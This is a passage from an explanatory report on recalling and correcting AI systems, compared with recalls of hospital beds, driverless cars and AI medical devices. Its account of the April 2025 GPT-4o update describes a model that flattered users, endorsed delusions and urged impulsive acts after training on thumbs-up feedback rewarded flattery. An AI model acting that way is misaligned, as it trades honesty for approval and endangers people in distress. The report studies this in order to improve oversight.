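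In the meantime, EconoTimes reports, users should keep the bed unplugged except when changing the patient's position, and have another person help operate it if possible. This reduces the risk of fire and unintended movement. But a patient who lives alone cannot lower the head of an unplugged bed during the night, and someone who normally uses the motor to sit up may pull on the rails instead.

Money will affect how many beds Medline repairs or replaces. In early November the company estimated that the recall and withdrawal would cost $50 million to $200 million, depending partly on how many customers take part, so it will spend less if fewer respond. Replacements and refunds may be available for certain products bought within the past five years. If Medline sold its beds at a steady rate from 2011, about two thirds were bought before then. Owners of these older beds may still qualify for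 a repair, but if a bed cannot be repaired, they could have to buy a new one or keep using the old one.

Repaired beds can go back to normal use under their original instructions. However, Medline has told home care customers to fit only its own rails and accessories, and it is now discontinuing those and its replacement parts. Unless the repair programme keeps supplying them, people whose rails or mattresses wear out will have to fit another company's products, and someone will need to measure the gaps again.

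## Repair and recall of AI systems already in use

Medline has to find its recalled beds one home at a time. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can replace the model without tracking down its users, because they all reach it through the company. OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT in about a day in April 2025, when, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used the service each week. Deciding that a model needs replacing, and with what, is harder than making the switch.

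A company in this position can choose among several repairs.

| Repair | What the company does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions | The model underneath keeps its tendencies |
| Rollback | Puts an earlier version back | The earlier version's faults return |
| New filter | Adds software that blocks or redirects some messages | It misses some harmful messages and stops some harmless ones |
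| Restricted feature | Switches off memory, for example, or bars children | People who relied on the feature lose it |
| Retraining | Adjusts the model and releases a new version | It takes longer and can introduce new faults |
| Withdrawal | Stops offering the model | Users move to another model with hazards of its own |

In the FDA's terms, most of these are corrections, and only withdrawal resembles a removal.

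### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to seek approval at the expense of truth or the user's interests "sycophancy".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to the last stage of training, in which the company adjusts the model to make replies that score well on a set of reward signals more likely. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with fresher data and changes to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the buttons probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened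 the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, much as a mattress and a bed frame can each be sound but leave a dangerous gap when used together.

Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. The release process had no test for it either, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

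The public noticed the problem within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. By Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in use for about five days, whereas hospital beds with dangerous gaps stayed in use for years after the FDA's alert.

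This fault was unusually easy to notice because it affected ordinary conversations and people could post screenshots of it. If the model had failed in only one conversation in 100,000, and only with people who were alone and in distress, few of them would have complained.

Five days is also a long time for a service of this size. If 0.15 per cent of weekly users were showing signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI later estimated, that would be

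500,000,000 × 0.0015 = 750,000 people in a week.

Nobody has published an estimate of how many of them the update harmed.

The version OpenAI restored wasn't especially safe either. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT in that period gave undesired replies in most of OpenAI's difficult test conversations about suicide. The Raines' son had died on 11 April, before the flattering update. The rollback removed the flattery that had embarrassed the company but didn't fix the older problem with conversations about suicide, which fewer people had noticed.

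Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let concerns about a model's personality, reliability or honesty block a release even when the figures looked good, to give more weight to testing by hand, and to consider an optional trial phase for volunteers. It said it would explain each update and its known limitations to users. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI can change them without asking anyone, and other developers don't have to adopt them.

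### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the model back for paying customers.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Many objected mainly to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts and all carried the protest's hashtag, so they give some people's reasons for objecting but can't be used to estimate how many people objected. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar reactions from Japan,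 including a user who had "cried all morning".

GPT-4o then stayed in ChatGPT for another 190 days, with a partial repair. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of 61,846 posts about the model, gives the dates. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch to another model in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive or emotional subject, whichever model the user had picked. The switch targeted the conversations in which GPT-4o was most likely to do harm and left the model available for the rest. Switching also complicates any later investigation, because a transcript may contain replies from more than one model.

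OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models offered the warmth and creative help that people had asked for, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users, so 0.1 per cent could still be several hundred thousand people. Small (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep the model and that several wrongful-death lawsuits name it.

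The announcement did not give safety as a reason. But Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff, known online as roon, who wrote in November 2025 that GPT-4o "is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". An aligned model behaves as its developers intend and in people's interests. Cost, lawsuits and safety may all have influenced the decision, and the published statements are not enough to determine how much each mattered. If safety was a reason, it is hard to explain why the company waited six months.

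The protests may also be weak evidence that the model was good for people. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), an assessment of psychological safety across several GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Such attachment may be part of the hazard for some users, but withdrawal can still hurt them, just as someone who uses a bed rail to get up loses that help when the maker recalls it. The FDA cannot order a hospital to give up a device if that would put patients at greater risk. No similar rule required OpenAI to consider the effect on people who relied on GPT-4o during a crisis, though two weeks' notice was better than the sudden removal in August.

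The replacements were also short-lived. OpenAI said feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped GPT-5.1, but its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o.

### Products that other companies build on a model

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept selling it to other companies through its application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model. OpenAI is scheduled to keep two of the 2024 versions running until 14 January 2027, 11 months after ChatGPT users lost access. A small firm's chatbot could therefore still be running on GPT-4o without its users knowing.

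Customers got notice of that shutdown on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, and its schedule gives no reason for the shorter period. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. If a model were dangerous, such an exception would leave some people exposed to the hazard.

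When a developer withdraws a model, each product built on it needs a replacement. Suppose the housing office's software switches to the model OpenAI recommends and keeps its old limit of a hundred words. The old model may have met the limit by omitting greetings, while the new one omits dates. Someone should test the software again with the new model, just as someone should remeasure the gap beside a bed rail after putting a new mattress on an old frame. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both models and compare the results, but this would reveal the problem only if the sample included a letter with an important date. Customers who have further trained a model on their own data lose their version when OpenAI shuts down the original.

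Withdrawing a model can also deprive outside investigators of evidence. Wu notes that the later GPT-4o used in ChatGPT was available to developers under a name that always pointed to the latest version. OpenAI removed that name on 17 February 2026 and has offered no fixed copy of the later model, so the most recent version of GPT-4o that outsiders can test dates from November 2024. OpenAI may have kept the later versions, but an independent engineer investigating a model used in April 2025 still has less to examine than one investigating a bed death, where the frame and rail are usually still there.

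### Copies that nobody can call back

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, it can roll back only the copies on its own servers. In a letter supporting open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, adds that users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. The developer can publish a corrected version and a warning, but it has no list of owners to contact, and some of them may prefer the faulty version.

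Portable bed rails present a similar problem, because a rail can pass from one family to another without its maker's knowledge. But unlike a rail, which can be in only one home at a time and eventually wears out, a model's parameters can be copied indefinitely.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* disputes the conclusion that regulators can do nothing. Most people get open-weight models from a host such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban could reach all of these companies, but not offshore services. Such a ban would be a useful recall where the harm is accidental, since a housing office or a clinic does not want to run a model that its supplier has disowned. It would do much less to stop someone who wants the dangerous version and has already saved a copy.

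Open weights also have a safety advantage because the customer decides when the model changes. A product that passed its tests in March will have the same model in September unless the customer replaces it, and an investigator can load the exact version involved in an incident and repeat the conversation. Microsoft's letter adds that customers can evaluate and adapt these models themselves. For a deployer that tests its products carefully, this control may be more useful than a developer's ability to repair the model remotely overnight. But many deployers will not test the model or hear about corrections to it.

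### Who can order a correction or withdrawal

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider with reason to believe that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must tell distributors and deployers (European Commission, *Article 20*). If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 20*). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments that delayed these dates also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

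National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, can already act. Their procedure, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* dates from 2 August 2026, works as follows in the European Commission's *Article 79* text:

1. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
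3. If the company does not do enough, the authority restricts, withdraws or recalls the system in its own country.
4. Other national authorities and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a practice that the Act bans outright.

The authorities can use this procedure only when a system breaches the Act. Most of the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so the authorities may find few breaches until December 2027. Article 82 also lets them deal with a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. That power could cover the AI equivalent of a hospital bed whose parts are each sound but fit together badly.

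For general-purpose models, the power belongs to the European Commission, which can "request" under *Article 93* that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Despite the word "request", refusal can lead to a fine. The provider can offer to reduce the risk in some other way, and the Commission can make that offer binding. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but in its answers to common questions the Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats withdrawal or recall as the most extreme case.

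It is unclear what a recall would mean for an open-weight model. The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines the recall of an AI system as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it once deployers have it. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the definition of a recall does not cover a copy on a hobbyist's laptop. Similarly, the FDA cannot order a company to recall a bed from a family. No provider could disable the hobbyist's copy anyway.

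In the United States, no federal statute gives an agency a general power to recall an AI model. Regulators of cars and medical devices can order recalls of the AI inside those products. The CPSC can do the same for consumer products, but its authority over a chatbot with no physical part is doubtful. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law on unfair and deceptive business practices, has come closest to recalling a model. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures. A 2023 settlement barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Each settlement followed an investigation of one company's conduct, so this kind of enforcement is slow and depends on showing that the company broke the law.

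National security is another possible ground for restricting a model. The 2026 order restricting access to some of Anthropic's models shows that the US government can limit a model's availability when it thinks the stakes are high enough. But the order is weak evidence of what would happen if a model were injuring a few users each month.

State attorneys general can sue under consumer protection law and ask a court to stop a practice. In December 2025, 42 Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, asking them among other things to:

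- test models for sycophantic and delusional replies before release;
- use documented recall procedures if they could not stop dangerous replies;
- keep a public log of incidents and respond to serious ones within a set time, such as 24 hours;
- notify users whom such replies may have harmed.

The letter cites the CPSC's recall checklist as an example of a recall procedure that could guide the withdrawal of a chatbot. The CPSC also recalls portable bed rails. The letter's last request concerns people who have already received bad advice, whom a rollback doesn't help. Replacing a model protects people from future bad replies, but someone who stopped taking medicine on the old model's advice still needs to be told that the advice was wrong.

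The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) describes the measures sought in the coalition's letter as demands and gives a deadline of 16 January 2026, although legally they were requests. The letter warns that companies without enough safeguards may be breaking state law, but a court would have to agree before any company had to withdraw a model.

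### How often companies withdraw a system

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to measure what happens after AI incidents. They started with the 1,365 records then in the AI Incident Database, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases that did not fit, which left 480. They then used software to search the reports for words suggesting that somebody had monitored the system, reported the incident or withdrawn the product.

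Of the 480 incidents, 276 (57.5 per cent) involved some form of recall, suspension or removal, usually after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. The researchers found no sign of a report to an authority in 82.9 per cent of the cases they thought serious enough for the EU's reporting rule. Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the incidents. The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits.

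The withdrawal figure is surprisingly high, and probably too high for AI incidents in general, because the database consists largely of cases that reached the news and bad publicity is a strong reason to switch a system off. A search for words such as "suspension" may also pick up articles in which a critic only demanded that a system be suspended. The researchers recommend checking their automated results against expert judgement.

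The figure on reporting needs even more caution. The EU's duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems had not taken effect when these events occurred, and many of them occurred outside Europe. A missing report therefore rarely meant that a company had broken the law, and companies may have reported some incidents privately. The figure is better evidence of how little the public can learn about notification than of whether companies notify anyone.

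Mumtaz and colleagues give most weight to their finding that 87.5 per cent of the incidents companies detected themselves showed full or partial compliance with the EU's monitoring rule, against 5.3 per cent of those that outsiders found. But they used the way an incident came to light as part of their evidence of monitoring, so much of this difference follows from their method. They acknowledge that 24 cases is a small group and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. The database also misses problems that companies find and fix quietly.

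### Whether incidents can produce a limit to test against

Incidents with chatbots have already led to rules. The attorneys general took much of their definition of sycophancy from OpenAI's account of the April update, so a company's explanation of its own mistake became part of what officials asked of the whole industry. But their definition of a "delusional" reply covers anything false or likely to mislead, even an ordinary error about a train time, so no model could pass a test for delusional replies.

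California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs. Megan Garcia, whose son died after using Character.AI, testified in favour of it. The law requires operators to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they made crisis referrals. People injured by a violation can sue. New York has a similar law on crisis referrals and reminders.

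An inspector can check much of this. The three-hour interval is as easy to measure as a 120 mm gap, although no fact about people determines the interval the way head width determines the gap in a rail. Referrals are also simple to check, because an inspector can send messages expressing suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and see whether it gives a crisis number.

A chatbot could pass a test that counts referrals and still be dangerous. If ChatGPT urged the Raines' son to seek help as often as OpenAI says, it would have done well on such a test, whatever else it told him. Narrow openings in a bed rail keep a patient's head out, but a crisis number only helps someone who calls it. The annual figures will also be hard to interpret, because referrals could rise through better detection, more users or more people in distress.

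A better limit would apply to the content of the replies, but it would be harder to write because a model's behaviour has no single value to measure. The opening in a bed rail is the same width for everyone, whereas a model's reply depends on the wording of the message, the earlier conversation, the system's stored memory and the deployer's instructions. Replies to the same message may also differ because the model's output is partly random. The model version may change from one week to the next, or even during a conversation.

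A limit would therefore have to be a rate, such as no more than one harmful reply in 1,000. To be 95 per cent confident that a model meets it, a tester who sees no harmful replies at all needs n trials, where

(1 − 0.001)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3,000.

A developer can run 3,000 test conversations in an afternoon. But the result holds only for conversations like the ones in the test, and a limit on single replies gives weak protection over a long exchange. If each reply had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one in 1,000 replies would be

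1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent.

This assumes that the model behaves as well at the end as at the beginning, which it may not. OpenAI estimates that nearly 1.3 million people in crisis use ChatGPT each week. If even one in 1,000 of them received a harmful reply, that would be about 1,300 people a week.

Testers can measure flattery without agreeing on an acceptable share of bad replies. They can describe a plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine, first as the user's own decision and then as a stranger's, and compare the model's replies. If the model congratulates the user but warns against the stranger's plan, the difference measures flattery. Medical advice should not depend on whose plan it is, so the target for that difference is close to zero. The comparison would miss a model that gives the same bad advice in both cases, so testers would still need a limit on harmful replies.

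A workable test would also need to copy some features of the bed test. Bed testers push the mattress to its worst position before measuring. The equivalent for an AI system is to test long conversations, with memory switched on and the deployer's own system prompt in place. The situations should come from real incidents, as the zones on a bed did. Some of the wording should be new each time and kept secret until the test, or developers may train their models to pass it. The tester should repeat each conversation several times, and the developer should rerun the whole test after every update, even a small one. For the April 2025 update, a simple comparison with the previous version would probably have been enough. OpenAI had both versions, and some of its staff already felt the new one was slightly off.

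## Driverless cars and AI medical devices, where reporting and recall already apply

US regulators can already require companies to report harm from AI in use and to repair the product in two fields, driving software and medical devices. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates driving software as car equipment. The FDA regulates medical devices that contain AI under the same rules as hospital beds.

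### What car companies must report

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in June 2021 and last amended it in 2025. Before the order, only some companies told the agency promptly about crashes. The order applies only to the companies it names. These make or operate vehicles with automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, or make "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays in charge. Private owners have no duty to report.

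A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the impact. Without that window, a company could leave out crashes in which the software handed control back to the driver a moment too late. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines:

| What happened in the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
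|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000, or less in some cases, such as a crash with no other vehicle | 15th of the next month | No report |

Until June 2025, companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to send an update on the tenth day.

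The time limit for reporting starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. The company does not have to decide whether its software was at fault, whereas AI developers under California's SB 53 have to make difficult judgements before they report. A car company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

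NHTSA publishes the reports every month and gives each crash an identifier so readers can match duplicates. Companies can ask the agency to withhold only three items, the ones an outside engineer would most want to read: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes other weaknesses in the data. Companies do not have to state how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the order produces crash counts but not crash rates. Some cars with driver assistance send their makers little data, and a maker may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it. A company that receives more data from its cars can therefore appear to have more crashes than one that receives less. Companies must also pass on new information they receive but,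 unlike the maker of a hospital bed after a death, they don't have to seek it out.

The current version of the order lasts three years from April 2025. NHTSA has announced a plan to make the requirements permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*.

### An incomplete report from Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

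Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the second movement to the software that chose the car's response to a collision. The software had classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is the safest response to many collisions, but when a person is on the ground in front of the car, the safest response is to stay still.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call and did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a recording, but a technical fault kept the part that showed the dragging from playing. The written report Cruise submitted that afternoon also left out the dragging, as did its ten-day report, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). But Cruise did give NHTSA the full recording on 3 October. The first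 written report that described the dragging came on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

The first two reports described only a collision that another driver had caused and that the car could hardly have avoided. They left out the part for which Cruise's software was responsible. The reporting rule worked in that a report arrived on time, but the recording was far more useful.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October, after two reports of Cruise cars hitting pedestrians and two public accounts of its cars coming too close to people in crosswalks. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists several grounds, including that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped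 driverless operations everywhere, and in early November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

Cruise had spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out how often the fault might recur. It estimated one collision with a risk of serious injury for every 10 million to 100 million miles of driving. That sounds rare, but Waymo, the rival company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was driving about two million miles a week by October 2025. At that mileage, the same fault would cause such a collision once every

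10,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 5 weeks, or at best once every

100,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 50 weeks.

Cruise could also test the software fix against the original accident, and it reported that a car with the fix would have stayed where it was.

The later penalties were modest. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024. That November it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks the terms within three years. California's utilities regulator fined it another $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise more than the three payments did.

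The settlement with NHTSA also required Cruise to report regularly on the miles its cars had driven in each postal area, its software updates, and the traffic violations it knew about. These reports would have helped the agency calculate crash rates and spot dangerous driving that had not led to a crash. But the terms applied only to Cruise, which soon went out of business.

NHTSA's investigation of Cruise shows how much the crash reports leave out. When the agency asked for Cruise's own records, the company identified 1,113 conflicts between its cars and pedestrians. *Automated Driving System* (2025), the notice that closed the case, records that five of these were collisions and that three people were injured. The Standing General Order did not require Cruise to report the near misses, which outnumbered the collisions by more than 200 to one.

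### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers on an ordinary two-lane road to stop when a school bus has stopped to let children on or off. In September 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars began stopping for school buses and then driving on while the buses' lights were still flashing.

Two features that were each reasonable on their own combined to cause the problem. Waymo had programmed its cars not to block certain vehicles, including buses, and this had caused no such trouble before. A software release dated 20 August then changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car with the new software could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

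NHTSA learned of the problem from the press. None of the cars had hit anything, so the Standing General Order did not apply. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened the investigation on 17 October, based on a single media report of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. Because Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week, the agency inferred that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

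Waymo's own monitoring had also detected an incident on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed new software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The repair was complete 56 days after the first known incident. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, after every car had the update. It owned all the cars, so it had no customers to notify.

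A recall filed after the repair still gives the regulator a stated defect and remedy to check, and Waymo's remedy was soon in doubt. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, refers to 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district in Texas. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the district told NHTSA that five of the incidents had happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update.

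That explanation cannot apply to an incident on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal body that investigates transport accidents, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. A test of the software alone would not have found this weakness, because the software stopped the car correctly and the mistake came from the assistant, who is also part of the system.

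Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He said they met thousands of school buses a week and had not collided with anything in these incidents. Education Week (2026) cites an estimate that drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. But human drivers also meet far more buses than Waymo's cars do, so a fair comparison needs the number of illegal passes per encounter for both.

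Miles are a poor denominator for this hazard because most are driven nowhere near a stopped school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, when its cars drove about 14 million miles, or one citation for every 1.2 million miles. The useful figure would be the share of encounters with stopped buses in which the car drove on. Waymo could calculate this from its logs, but nobody had such a log for bed rails.

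On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Austin's 19 incidents were already on file in November 2025, so the agency must know of many later ones.

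Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but few school buses run in the summer, and a citation depends on somebody noticing the violation. The investigation should be able to determine whether violations have continued, since NHTSA can ask for the company's records of every encounter with a school bus.

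A collision in the same period was reported to the regulator much faster. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA that day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) shows that the agency opened its investigation the day it received that report.

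### Why the reports lead to repairs

A crash is easy to notice and define. It usually leaves damage, and often a witness or a police record, so a company that hides one risks being found out. The school bus incidents left no damage, but Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing cars, so the evidence came from an organisation that was independent of Waymo and had good reason to complain.

The companies also control their cars, so Waymo can limit where its cars go while engineers work on a repair. In spring 2026 it found that its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road and then drive into the water. According to NHTSA, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April. The permanent repair was still in development when the agency received Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on 6 May. NHTSA says Waymo also restricted freeway driving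 after a later fault that could send cars into closed freeway construction zones. Temporary limits like these reduce the danger without taking the whole service away from people who rely on it.

NHTSA receives the crash reports, investigates defects, oversees recalls and can reopen a case when a remedy fails. With bed rails, by comparison, it was unclear which of two agencies was responsible. California can also suspend permits, which is useful because the state can act before anyone has worked out the cause of a crash.

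Turning incidents into standards is taking longer. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes federal work, prompted by mishaps, on new requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. The same month, the Department of Transportation urged companies to keep their cars out of the way of police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. NHTSA hopes to define driving skills that testers can check with objective, repeatable tests. Stopping for a school bus is a good candidate because the law already defines what a driver must do.

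### AI in medical devices

The record for medical devices is weaker, even though the reporting duties are older and also cover hospitals. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) examined whether such reports could support a national programme on AI and patient safety. They reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI or machine learning and judged that 108 (25.2 per cent) were possibly related to the AI, while 148 (34.5 per cent) contained too little information to tell.

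The share related to AI could therefore be as low as 25 per cent, if none of the unclear reports involved it, or as high as

(108 + 148) ÷ 429 ≈ 60 per cent.

The FDA's bed reports were vague about which gap had trapped a patient, but they established that a rail was involved. In more than a third of these device reports, a reviewer could not tell whether the AI was involved. Handley and colleagues concluded that a programme would need more than the existing reports.

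Better forms would solve only part of the problem, because an error by diagnostic software may not look like an incident. Suppose a hospital uses software that flags bleeding on brain scans and misses 5 per cent of cases. The hospital then buys a new scanner whose images differ slightly from those the software was trained on, and the miss rate rises to 10 per cent. If 200 patients a year have a bleed, the software now misses 20 of them instead of 10. Each extra miss looks like the ones everybody expected, and a doctor who also overlooked the bleed may blame themselves. To discover the change, someone has to compare the software's results with the final diagnoses for all the patients.

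*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3 per cent) accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, followed by delayed or lost function. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

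The many early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed faults that ordinary use soon exposed. Lee and colleagues also found that recalls were more common among devices without clinical validation, meaning tests of how well they work on patients or patient data. The lack of validation may not have caused the recalls, since some types of device may be both harder to validate and more prone to faults. The recalls are weak evidence that hospital reporting works, because makers find some faults themselves. A low number of recalls would not be reassuring either, because a slow decline in accuracy like the one in the brain scan example could go on for years without prompting a recall.

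The FDA has begun to pay more attention to how these devices perform after sale. In December 2024 it published final guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to its AI, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This allows faster repairs and requires the manufacturer to set its tests in advance, which would have been useful for the ChatGPT update of April 2025.

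In January 2025, FDA draft guidance recommended that makers plan how to monitor their devices' performance. That September, the FDA asked the public how to measure performance in real use and how to detect a decline when patients, equipment or medical practice change. These are the right questions for the brain scan example, but neither document obliges a maker to measure anything, and the maker may not have the data. Waymo can read the logs of every car it owns, but the maker of a brain scan device would need the final diagnoses, which are in the hospitals' records.

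### What general-purpose AI lacks

Some incidents with general-purpose AI are similar to car crashes. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers or submits a false form, the event has a date, an outside victim and a trace in the developer's logs. A regulator could require developers to report such an event within five days of any notice of it, whoever was at fault, much as NHTSA does for crashes. The reports would be most useful if developers also had to preserve the logs, since the recording exposed the gap in Cruise's account.

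Harm from AI advice or summaries is closer to the missed bleed. Tenants also lose flats when no AI is involved, and there was no recording of how the incomplete summary led to this tenant losing theirs. A duty to report obvious events would capture few of these cases. Regulators would need to take regular measurements, such as comparing a sample of summaries with the original letters.

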